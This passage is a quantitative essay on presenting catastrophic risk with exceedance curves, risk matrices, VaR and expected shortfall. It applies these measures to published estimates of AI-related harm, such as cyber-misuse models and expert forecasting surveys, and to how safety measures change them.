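Underwriters, company boards and security managers might read these graphs better than the public does, but none of the experiments above tested this by giving them a loss exceedance curve. But *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of research on presenting risk, found that understanding of probability varies among scientific experts as well as the general public. It also found that bar charts and icon arrays (grids of small symbols, some highlighted) improve comprehension. Numbers worked better than words alone, and a combination of the two may be best.

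*Communicating Flood Risk Uncertainty for Decision-Making in Aotearoa-New Zealand* (Ash, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online survey and focus groups with professionals from regional councils, national response agencies and private companies that use flood information. The participants rated maps of a flood's depth and extent more useful than exceedance probabilities. They considered probabilities of 0.5% and 0.1% a year useful for long-term development planning, and 1% and 5% better suited to emergency plans and measures to reduce flood damage. They also wanted more context, such as land use, building types and the cost of rebuilding.

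These are opinions about usefulness, not measurements of understanding, and people sometimes feel confident with a familiar display but do worse with it. A preference for maps is still reasonable, because an emergency planner needs to know which streets will flood, and an exceedance curve doesn't show that. Lloyd's asks for named disaster scenarios as well as points on a curve, so it gets both kinds of information.

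The vocabulary is awkward. The summary by Ash and colleagues, for example, calls 0.5% and 0.1% the "larger" annual probabilities and 1% and 5% the "lower" ones, presumably because the rarer floods are bigger.

### The same events in a risk matrix

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a curve. It is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other, and each risk is rated by the cell it falls in. People can fill one in during a meeting without calculating anything. The labels are often a problem because words such as "likely" mean different things to different people, but a matrix can give misleading ratings even when every band has exact limits.

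Suppose a company gives an event a frequency score of 3 if it happens at least once in ten years, 2 if it happens between once in ten and once in a hundred years, and 1 if it is rarer. It gives the loss a score of 1 up to $5 billion, 2 up to $50 billion and 3 above that, then multiplies the two scores.

| Event | Frequency score | Loss score | Rating | Contribution to the mean ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
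| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |

The matrix rates B as the worst risk, although D's average annual loss is ten times as large. D gets the same rating as A, whose average annual loss is a twentieth of D's. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, proved in 2008 that matrices can give higher ratings to smaller risks. He also showed that when severe events tend to be rarer than mild ones, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Severe events tend to be rarer among these four, as they do for most natural hazards.

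The ranking would improve if every band covered a factor of ten and the company added the scores instead of multiplying them. D would then rank first, and A, B and C would tie. But each cell would cover a hundredfold range of expected losses, so some events would still be ranked in the wrong order. An event with a frequency of 0.009 and a loss of 400 would have an expected loss of 3.6 a year but still rank below D, because its loss falls in a lower band.

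A matrix also rates scenarios one at a time. If an analyst divided D into ten variants, each a tenth as frequent, the improved matrix would give every variant the same rating as A. The exceedance curve would not change, because it adds the variants' frequencies together. A matrix may be good enough for deciding which risks to discuss first, but it is a poor basis for deciding which risk to spend money on.

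### A report in five lines

The following report on the four events gives decision-makers the main results without making them read a curve. It assumes the accompanying graph ends at $100 billion, the 250-year loss, where many published tables stop.

1. **Chance of large losses:** There is a 2.7% chance of losing at least $10 billion next year, and a 56% chance that this will happen in at least one of the next 30 years. For $100 billion, the chances are 0.7% and 19%.
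2. **Average annual loss:** $2.8 billion, although 88 years in 100 have no loss.
3. **Average over the worst 1% of years:** $254 billion.
4. **Beyond the graph:** Events costing more than $100 billion account for 71% of the average annual loss.
5. **Left out:** Any event costing more than $1,000 billion. Experts also disagree about how often the largest event happens, and the average annual loss could be $1.8 billion or $3.8 billion.

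The first line uses percentages because return periods made people think a flood was due. It gives two time periods because the 30-year figure gets more attention but may confuse people on its own, and two sizes of loss because one can't suit every decision. People prefer concrete references, which is a reason to add what each loss would mean, for example that $100 billion is twice the company's capital. The 30-year figures assume that the frequencies are known, but averaging over the five experts' estimates for D would still give 19% for a loss of at least $100 billion.

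The average needs its own line because people misjudge it when they have only a cumulative curve. The third line states expected shortfall at the 99% level in ordinary words. The case for including it is mathematical, since expected shortfall depends on the size of the losses beyond the 99% point. None of the experiments above tested whether people understand it, and a reader could mistake it for the worst possible loss.

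The fourth line is there because the graph alone leaves out the events that contribute most of the average. Extending the graph to $1,000 billion would reduce the 71% to zero, but only because the list of events stops at D, so the last line has to mention what the model excludes. Such omissions can matter a great deal. For example, the Reactor Safety Study's comparison of reactors with meteorites left out later cancers.

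## What AI catastrophe estimates report, and the curves they allow

None of the main published estimates of harm from AI yet supports a five-line report like the one on the four events. Some give an average without the distribution, and others give only the chance of exceeding a single threshold.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published some of the most detailed loss models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine kinds of attack, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by the most capable states. In each model, the expected annual damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an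 attempt succeeds and the damage when it does.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the modellers list its steps, such as getting into a network and then moving between its machines. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the model multiplies the chances. An attack with five steps and an 80% chance at each succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, so modest help at every step nearly doubles the number of successful attacks.

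Each model's baseline is a world where AI gives attackers no useful help. Experts then estimate how the four quantities would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. The modellers define that ability by the hardest task the system can solve on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The "state of the art" setting represents AI as of October 2025, when the best scores used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The "saturated" setting represents AI that can reliably do every task on both.

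This takes a lot of expert time, because a single model can require 50 sets of estimates from each person. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted worked on only one model, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight models, the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

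With the AI of 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine models, and phishing had the largest proportional increase. Damage was higher still in the saturated setting. None of the four quantities was the main cause in every model.

In the models of espionage and of ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated specialists expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, which may be true. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean by itself. For quantities such as damage, the models use a distribution with a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. With values of 1, 5 and 1,000, the mean is about 170. Lowering only the maximum to 100 reduces the mean to about 20.

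The simulated specialists may also understate the risk in the other models. On the one model that both groups estimated, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated specialists'. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, and they warn that nine narrow scenarios don't add up to total cyber risk.

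### Twenty attacks a year

In each run of the models, the program picks one expert, draws one value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies them to get a possible value of the average annual damage. The resulting range of dollar amounts with probabilities is therefore a distribution of possible averages, not of the damage in a single year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), confirms that all the randomness comes from doubt about the parameters, not from variation in outcomes.

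This method can support one of the paper's examples of a useful claim, that above a certain benchmark score we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. It can't support the other kind of claim in the abstract, that damage in a year has a given chance of exceeding a given amount.

Two risks can have the same expected annual damage but very different chances of an extreme loss. Suppose attackers succeed 20 times a year on average, and the average damage is $5 million, so the expected annual damage is $100 million. If every attack costs exactly $5 million, losses in nearly all years are between $60 million and $145 million. Now suppose instead that 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the other costs $4 billion. The expected annual damage is still about $100 million, but a typical year costs only about $20 million, and there is a 2% chance each year of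 losing more than $4 billion. Even experts who knew all four of SaferAI's quantities exactly would not know which of the two cases applied.

Simulating many individual years for each draw of the quantities, as described earlier, would give the missing curve. Murray and colleagues left this out to keep the first version simple, but list it as a possible extension. It would require more computing and also information on how much the worst attacks would cost compared with the average one, which the experts were not asked to estimate. The paper warns that the method probably underestimates total risk when tails are heavy, and recommends modelling the tail separately. The cyber report also suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount rather than the expected harm.

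Perrier's proposal does give the tail its own distribution, from which an analyst can calculate VaR and ES. Modelling the tail separately could also change the average for cyber losses. If the estimates that Chen and Wang collected are right, the mean cyber loss is infinite without a cap, and expected annual damage depends mostly on the largest loss the modeller allows.

The display of results can also hide the tail. SaferAI's charts show the mean as a bar and the middle 50% of runs as an error bar. In the human experts' ransomware estimates, the mean lies above that range because a few very high values pull it up. A VaR for AI calculated only from outcomes between the 10th and 90th percentiles would be worse, since it would discard the tail that VaR is supposed to describe. Trimming the four-event example this way would reduce its average from 2.8 to about 0.02.

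### Five levels of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, assuming that nobody took additional precautions against AI risks.

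This format is close to an exceedance curve, because adding up the probabilities from the most severe level down gives the chance of each level or worse. The table adds the last column to an invented distribution from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a web page by the research group behind the study.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Probability | This level or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
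| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | 20% | 100% |
| 2. Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | 30% | 80% |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | 30% | 50% |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | 15% | 20% |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | 5% | 5% |

The web page reduces the distribution to an average level of 2.55. The average has the same fault as the risk matrix in the previous section, because the level rises by one when the loss rises about a hundredfold. The catastrophic level contributes a tenth of the score but at least $5 billion of the expected loss, while the other four levels together contribute at most about $1.5 billion. A risk with a 45% chance of minor harm and a 55% chance of substantial harm also scores 2.55, but its expected loss is at most $55 million, about a ninetieth of that $5 billion.

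The study reports both the average level and the chance of catastrophic harm. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average level:

| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
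| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or by accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states release unsafe systems because they are racing each other. Three risks have the same average level, but their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%. Of the 24 risks, 18 have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

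The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts. They don't show the range of possible losses or the spread of opinion among the experts, who disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

The 21.5% covers ten kinds of harm, so it is not the chance of a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. MIT FutureTech, which publishes the full scale, instructed the experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. The catastrophic level therefore also includes a global loss of privacy and the worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who expected one of these and no deaths could have given the same answer as one who expected a pandemic.

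The scale also has a gap, because a loss of $50 billion is too large to count as severe and too small to count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues created the gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, after experts testing the survey pointed out that some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The question also doesn't separate one large event from a total built up over five years. One expert, for instance, judged discrimination by a yearly cost of more than $20 billion, which would be the sum of a vast number of small decisions. Insurers would put such losses on an aggregate curve and the loss from a single cyber attack on an occurrence curve.

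The 24 risks can't be combined into a total either. The study doesn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and it describes them as likely to be correlated. The five figures in the table, taken at face value, imply a chance of 21.5% if the catastrophes overlap as much as possible, 63% if they are independent and 90% if no two can happen together. Some categories also overlap in meaning, so an AI-designed bioweapon could count under either of the first two.

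The probabilities may be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. They also cite research showing that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) do.

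### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. One question was how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an event happened, there was an even chance of it coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031.

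Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough chance of 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. The 2031 figure is hard to reconcile with the Delphi study, in which a single category of risk had a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, with the same financial threshold and a far higher threshold for deaths. We can't tell from the published figures whether the Delphi panel was more pessimistic or was thinking of lost privacy and gradual losses that the institute's question excludes.

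The 2026 survey also included a much larger loss, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years because of AI. The institute asked for this probability under two assumptions about technical progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median experts' answers:

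| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Separating the scenarios lets readers see how much of the risk depends on the speed of progress. But a single curve would also require the probability of each scenario, including any between the two. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and equally likely, the chance by 2050 would be 3%. If slow progress were nine times as likely as rapid progress, it would be 1.4%.

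The survey's cybercrime questions come closest to what an insurer would want. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. These are two points on an exceedance curve for one kind of loss in one year, and the FBI's figures will eventually show how accurate they were.

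Even these estimates don't cover the tail, so the 1% loss depends on which distribution an analyst fits to the two points. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for losses, gives about $190 billion, while a power law gives about $350 billion. To resolve the difference, the experts would have to estimate the 5% and 1% losses directly, which people find much harder than estimating quartiles.

### Joining the dots

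The same institute asked about even larger losses in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it held in 2022 and published in 2023. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the chance that it would cause human extinction by then. It is tempting to put these estimates on the same graph as the 2026 result:

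| Survey | Loss | Deadline | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| 2022 | 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The percentages fall as the losses grow, as they should on an exceedance curve. A straight line on logarithmic axes from the experts' 62% at 50 deaths to their 12% at 800 million gives a 23% chance of an event that kills at least a million people. The experts of 2026 also estimated the chance of losing 10% of humanity by 2050, at 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. Using these estimates instead of the 12% lowers the chance of at least a million deaths to 14% and 5%, respectively. No one asked the experts about a million deaths, so the result depends on which points the analyst joins.

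The deadlines alone make the line meaningless. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 62% chance by 2050 would become about 95% by 2100. But few people expect it to stay constant, and the survey has no expert forecasts for after 2050.

Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts for the smallest loss but much lower ones for the two largest, so taking one point from each group would change the line's slope. The 2022 forecasts also predate ChatGPT's release that November, so some of the change between the two surveys may reflect what people have learned about AI since then rather than the difference between losing 50 people and losing 800 million.

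A graph's horizontal axis needs one unit, but "50 deaths or $100 billion" has two. A software failure that cost $100 billion without killing anyone would count, so the 62% is only an upper limit on the median expert's probability of at least 50 deaths, which could be far lower. It is also only an upper limit on the probability of at least $100 billion in damage, because an accident that killed 50 people would count even if it caused much less damage.

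The two 2022 estimates can be reported together as a record of what one group believed, because they have the same deadline and both concern deaths. The experts gave extinction about a quarter of the probability they gave to losing at least 10% of humanity. Both points are for extreme losses, and the rest of the curve remains unspecified.

### Questions for a single panel

A usable curve would need one group of people to answer a connected set of questions. Each would have to specify:

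1. one kind of loss, with deaths and money in separate questions;
2. five or six sizes of loss, from a few dozen deaths to everyone alive;
3. one period, the same for every size;
4. whether the loss comes from the largest single event or from all events in the period;
5. how large a part AI must play for a loss to count, and whether to include harm that would have happened anyway;
6. the assumed level of AI progress and of precautions, with a probability for each combination.

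The researchers should also publish each person's answers as a separate curve. Medians for each question don't show whether the people worried about small losses are also worried about large ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has already linked each expert's answers for another purpose, to calculate AI's share of that expert's estimate of total catastrophic risk. The median share this century was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

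Six answers can be surprisingly informative. Suppose one panellist gives these invented probabilities for the largest AI-caused event of the next ten years:

| Deaths, at least | Probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 10 million | 0.5% |
| 800 million | 0.1% |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 0.02% |

The 99% VaR lies between 100,000 and 10 million deaths. An analyst can bound the mean and the 99% ES by putting every event at the bottom of its band and then at the top. Expected deaths are then between 2.3 million and 11.4 million, and the ES is between 228 million and 1.1 billion.

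Those ranges are wide. Nearly two thirds of the uncertainty about the mean comes from the band between 800 million deaths and extinction, so one more question at about 3 billion deaths would reduce it more than several questions about smaller events. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty left by the gaps between questions, and don't include the panellist's own doubt or disagreement with the rest of the panel.

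### Legal thresholds without probabilities

Lawmakers and AI companies have also set loss thresholds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to a sufficiently large loss in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act originally set a slightly different threshold, but later amendments brought the law close to California's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as a much larger loss.

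The table compares these thresholds with those in the two surveys. Dividing each threshold's financial damage by its number of deaths gives the amount of damage that counts as equivalent to one death.

| Source | People | Money | Money per death | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million | None |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million | None |
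| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 killed | $100 billion | $2 billion | 62% by 2050 |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 | Up to 21.5% per risk by 2030 |

The last two thresholds use the same amount of money, but their death counts differ by a factor of 20,000. No single curve could pass through both unless deaths and money were separated first. The thresholds probably weren't meant to set an exact exchange rate between deaths and money, but anyone who compares the percentages is implicitly using one.

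The laws don't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", so the threshold could be one chance in ten or one in 10,000. Two companies could study the same model, agree that it has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $1 billion loss, and disagree about whether that is a catastrophic risk. American aviation rules avoid this problem by specifying both the severity and the probability. According to Murray and colleagues, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

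Lawmakers have reasons to leave the probability out of a law. If companies had to show that a risk was below 0.1%, they would have an incentive to produce a model that gave 0.09%, much as insurers can choose the model with the lowest loss. A company can still use a loss size without a probability, somewhat like one of Lloyd's disaster scenarios, to decide which dangers to investigate and which incidents to prepare for. But a regulator can't use it to judge whether the danger is now acceptable or has fallen since last year.

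### Where insurers' curves stop

Insurers have some experience with losses that spread through shared technology. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, estimated the insured loss at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Parametrix, a cyber insurance firm, put the direct cost to the largest American companies at about $5.4 billion. Modellers can estimate losses from a similar event much as they do for a hurricane, by listing which customers depend on the same software or cloud service and calculating what each policy would pay if that software or service failed.

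Investors accept some of these calculations. The Lloyd's insurer Beazley arranged the first catastrophe bond for cyber risk in January 2023, for $45 million.

The simplest way to include AI in such a model is to change the frequency of attacks that already happen. Suppose AI doubled the frequency of events A and B in the four-event example and left C and D unchanged. The chance that a year's largest loss is at least $10 billion would rise from 2.7% to 4.6%, and the average annual loss would rise from $2.8 billion to $3.1 billion. The chance of a loss above $10 billion would stay at 0.7%. This approach may be reasonable for phishing and ordinary ransomware, but it assumes AI does not affect the tail.

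The data are poor even for familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues found that victims often conceal attacks and that criminals reveal little about their failures, so nobody knows what share of attempts succeed. Figures more than a year old may be misleading because attackers, unlike storms, adapt to defences, and defenders adapt in turn.

Policy terms also keep many of the worst losses off insurers' curves. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Several of SaferAI's scenarios, including some sabotage of infrastructure, could fall under such exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk introduced optional wording that insurers can use to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer's curve shows what the insurer would pay, so a new exclusion can lower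 the curve without reducing the danger to anyone else. A government that used the curve would first have to add the excluded losses back in.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued against relying on such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from many similar crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Human extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor see no good evidence that anyone's judgement is reliable on this question.

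A strong forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary questions barely test very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unlikely events a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If the events are independent and none happens, the record favours the lower forecast by 20 to 1 only after about 330 events. Even then, success on 330 assorted events may be weak evidence of how well a forecaster understands AI.

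The disagreement in the surveys supports this objection. In 2022 the median expert put the probability of extinction at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. A policy that made sense at 3% might look wasteful at 0.38%, and neither group has data that would persuade the other.

An event set is also incomplete if nobody has imagined some of the events. SaferAI chose scenarios partly by how common they had been in the past, and its modellers say that a completely new kind of attack would need a different method. Such models normally include a "leak" term, a small probability for routes to harm that nobody has listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Kaplan and Garrick had proposed a category for unlisted scenarios 44 years earlier.

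One answer is that the objection is stronger for some parts of a curve than for others. Companies and police forces record thousands of cyber losses every year, so forecasts of ordinary losses can be tested. The median expert in the 2026 survey expects reported American cybercrime losses for 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. If reported losses turned out to be $60 billion, that would show that the experts had badly misjudged at least the part of the curve that covers ordinary losses. No comparable test exists for estimates of the chance of losing 10% of humanity, and accurate cybercrime forecasts would be weak evidence that those estimates are right.

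Numbers also make disagreement easier to examine. If one expert says that AI will "significantly" increase cyber damage and another says it won't, they may not actually disagree. With SaferAI's format, they have to say whether they differ about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage. Murray and colleagues add that a model predicting a tenfold increase can be corrected if damage then stays flat. This is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't make their first results accurate enough to write a law or price insurance.

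Surveys and event-based models can partly make up for each other's omissions. The 2026 question covered any AI-driven event above the threshold, including ones nobody has thought of, while a model covers only the events on its list. If the same experts answered both kinds of question, the difference between their overall probability and the model's total would estimate how much probability they think the list leaves out. This estimate would still be a guess, but readers could see its size, which they can't when the leak term is zero.

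Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Someone has to choose that range, and a family of curves is one way to record it. If a measure looks worthwhile on both the lowest and the highest curve, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision to adopt it. If it looks worthwhile only on the highest, the objection is strongest, because the case for the measure then rests entirely on the part of the curve with the least evidence.

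## Reporting what a safety measure achieves

A decision-maker needs to know where a safety measure changes the exceedance curve and by how much. When the worst losses are rare, comparing a single figure before and after the measure can make the best option look useless.

### Three confidence levels, three winners

Suppose a government can afford one of three measures that cost the same. The first would prevent event B, the second would halve the frequency of C, and the third would halve the frequency of D. The VaR and ES figures below are for the largest event of the year, in billions of dollars.

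| Measure | Average annual loss | 99% VaR | 99.5% VaR | 99.9% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 253 |
| Remove B | 2.6 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Halve C | 2.55 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 230 |
| Halve D | 1.8 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 154 |

Halving D reduces the average annual loss by 1.0, five times as much as removing B, and it also lowers ES the most. But the 99% VaR stays at 10 because D was already much rarer than 1 year in 100. A ministry aiming to bring its 99% VaR below 5 would remove B and leave D untouched, even though D causes 71% of the average loss.

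Raising the confidence level only changes which measure lowers VaR. At 99.5% only halving C lowers it, and at 99.9% only halving D does. Each VaR falls only when a measure pushes some probability below that VaR's cut-off. Halving D's frequency barely lowers the 99.9% VaR, since it brings D's annual probability to 0.09995%, just under the 0.1% cut-off. A 49% cut would have left that VaR at 1,000.

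ES ranks these three measures correctly, but it can also miss a benefit. Removing A would save 0.1 a year but leave the 99% ES at 253, because the worst 1% of years include none in which A is the largest event.

A safety measure can also lower VaR while raising the average annual loss and ES. Kunreuther, Michel-Kerjan and Pauly (2013), in *Making America More Resilient toward Natural Disasters*, describe the "levee effect", in which people feel completely safe behind a new levee and build there, so a breach does more damage than it would have otherwise. After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965, the Army Corps of Engineers agreed to build large levees, and between 1967 and 1972 the city's planners approved new subdivisions in areas that Betsy had flooded. In the four-event example, a levee might stop every B but attract enough building to raise the loss from D by a fifth,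 to 1,200. The 99% VaR would then fall from 10 to 1, while the average annual loss would rise from 2.8 to 3.0 and the 99% ES from 253 to 290.

VaR is still a sensible measure for someone whose main concern is staying solvent. The Cato Institute's *Managing Catastrophe Risk* uses catastrophe models to estimate how insurers are affected when homeowners in Oakland and Miami protect their houses. If nobody in Oakland does so, a small insurer can sell only 89% of its intended policies while keeping its chance of insolvency below 1%. If half the homeowners do, it can sell all of them. VaR captures this benefit because a 1% limit on the chance of insolvency is a limit on the 99% VaR.

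### All-or-nothing losses

Some risks have only two outcomes, no loss or a loss of L. If the loss has probability p, VaR can take only two values:

VaR_α = 0 if p ≤ 1 − α, and L if p > 1 − α

ES averages the VaRs from α to 100%, and the VaR at a level u is L when p is greater than 1 − u, and zero otherwise. If p is at least 1 − α, this holds throughout the range, so ES is L. If p is smaller, it holds for only the top p of a range that is 1 − α wide. Therefore:

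ES_α = L × min(1, p / (1 − α))

The next table shows three measures that each halve the probability of a loss of 100.

| Probability | Mean loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% to 3% | 6 to 3 | 100 to 100 | 100 to 100 |
| 1.2% to 0.6% | 1.2 to 0.6 | 100 to 0 | 100 to 60 |
| 0.6% to 0.3% | 0.6 to 0.3 | 0 to 0 | 60 to 30 |

The first measure prevents the most harm but changes neither the 99% VaR nor the 99% ES. When the probability of the loss is above 1%, the worst 1% of outcomes all include the loss, so ES stays the same until the probability falls below 1%. Below 1%, ES is exactly 100 times the mean loss, so it adds no information beyond the mean.

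ES does add information if the safety measure changes the size of the loss. Kunreuther and colleagues imagine a family whose house has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a severe flood. Flood-proofing would reduce the damage by $40,000, so an insurer could cut the family's premium by $400 a year. A five-year loan to pay for the $1,200 of work would cost about $290 a year, so the reduction in average loss is enough to justify the work. If the flood would otherwise cost $100,000, the work reduces the family's 99% ES from $100,000 to $60,000. Its 99% VaR is zero with or without the work. The $400 annual saving is the right figure to compare with the loan payments, but the $40,000 reduction in damage matters more to a family with no insurance and few savings.

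### Extinction

Human extinction is the clearest all-or-nothing loss. If there is a 0.1% chance over some period that all 8 billion people alive die, the 99% ES is 800 million deaths. A reader could easily mistake this for a forecast of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but the calculation has only two outcomes, zero deaths and 8 billion. "A 0.1% chance that everyone dies" is shorter and harder to misread.

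ES also distorts comparisons. The 2022 tournament's median estimates of extinction risk from AI were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, which correspond to 99% ES figures of 8 billion and about 3 billion deaths. An eightfold difference in probability therefore becomes a less than threefold difference in ES. If a safety measure halved the risk, the superforecasters' ES would also halve, but the experts' would stay at 8 billion, even though by their estimate the measure removes eight times as much risk.

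If outcomes other than extinction are possible, an exceedance curve is useful for reporting them, but what it shows depends on what counts as a loss. For example, shelters might let 10,000 people survive half of the catastrophes that would otherwise kill everyone. They would barely change a curve of deaths, because 7,999,990,000 deaths and 8 billion deaths are practically the same point on it, but they would halve the probability of extinction. Whether that benefit is small or enormous depends on whether the loss includes the people who would have lived later.

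If an estimate of what a safety measure achieves includes future people, somebody has to decide how many to count. At 100 million births a year, counting a thousand years of lost future adds 100 billion people, and counting a hundred thousand years adds 10 trillion. This choice can determine which projects look best. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of spending charitable money, tests two assumptions about how long the benefit of preventing an existential catastrophe lasts. If it lasts between 100 and 1,000 years, the expected value of projects to prevent such a catastrophe is comparable to that of campaigns to get hens out of cages. If it lasts between 10,000 and 100,000 years, the projects are between 5 and about 100 times as cost-effective as the next-best option.

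Some people don't regard the absence of future generations as a loss, and a risk analyst can't settle whether it is one. The analyst can avoid the question by plotting deaths among people now alive and stating the probability of extinction separately. Halving that probability halves the expected loss from extinction, whatever value the reader gives to L, the loss if extinction occurs. That value matters when the reader compares extinction with smaller disasters, or preventing it with other uses of the money.

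### Two curves from the same random draws

For losses of different sizes, the most informative display is the curve with the measure and the curve without it on the same axes. A short table of probabilities at named loss sizes can accompany it. For the three measures, these are the annual chances that the largest event reaches each size:

| Loss of at least ($ billion) | No measure | Remove B | Halve C | Halve D |
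|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.66% | 0.70% | 2.42% | 2.57% |
| 100 | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.45% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.10% |

Removing B gives the lowest chance of losing at least 10, while halving D gives the lowest chance of losing 1,000. The curves cross, but even someone who weighs every dollar of loss equally would choose to halve D.

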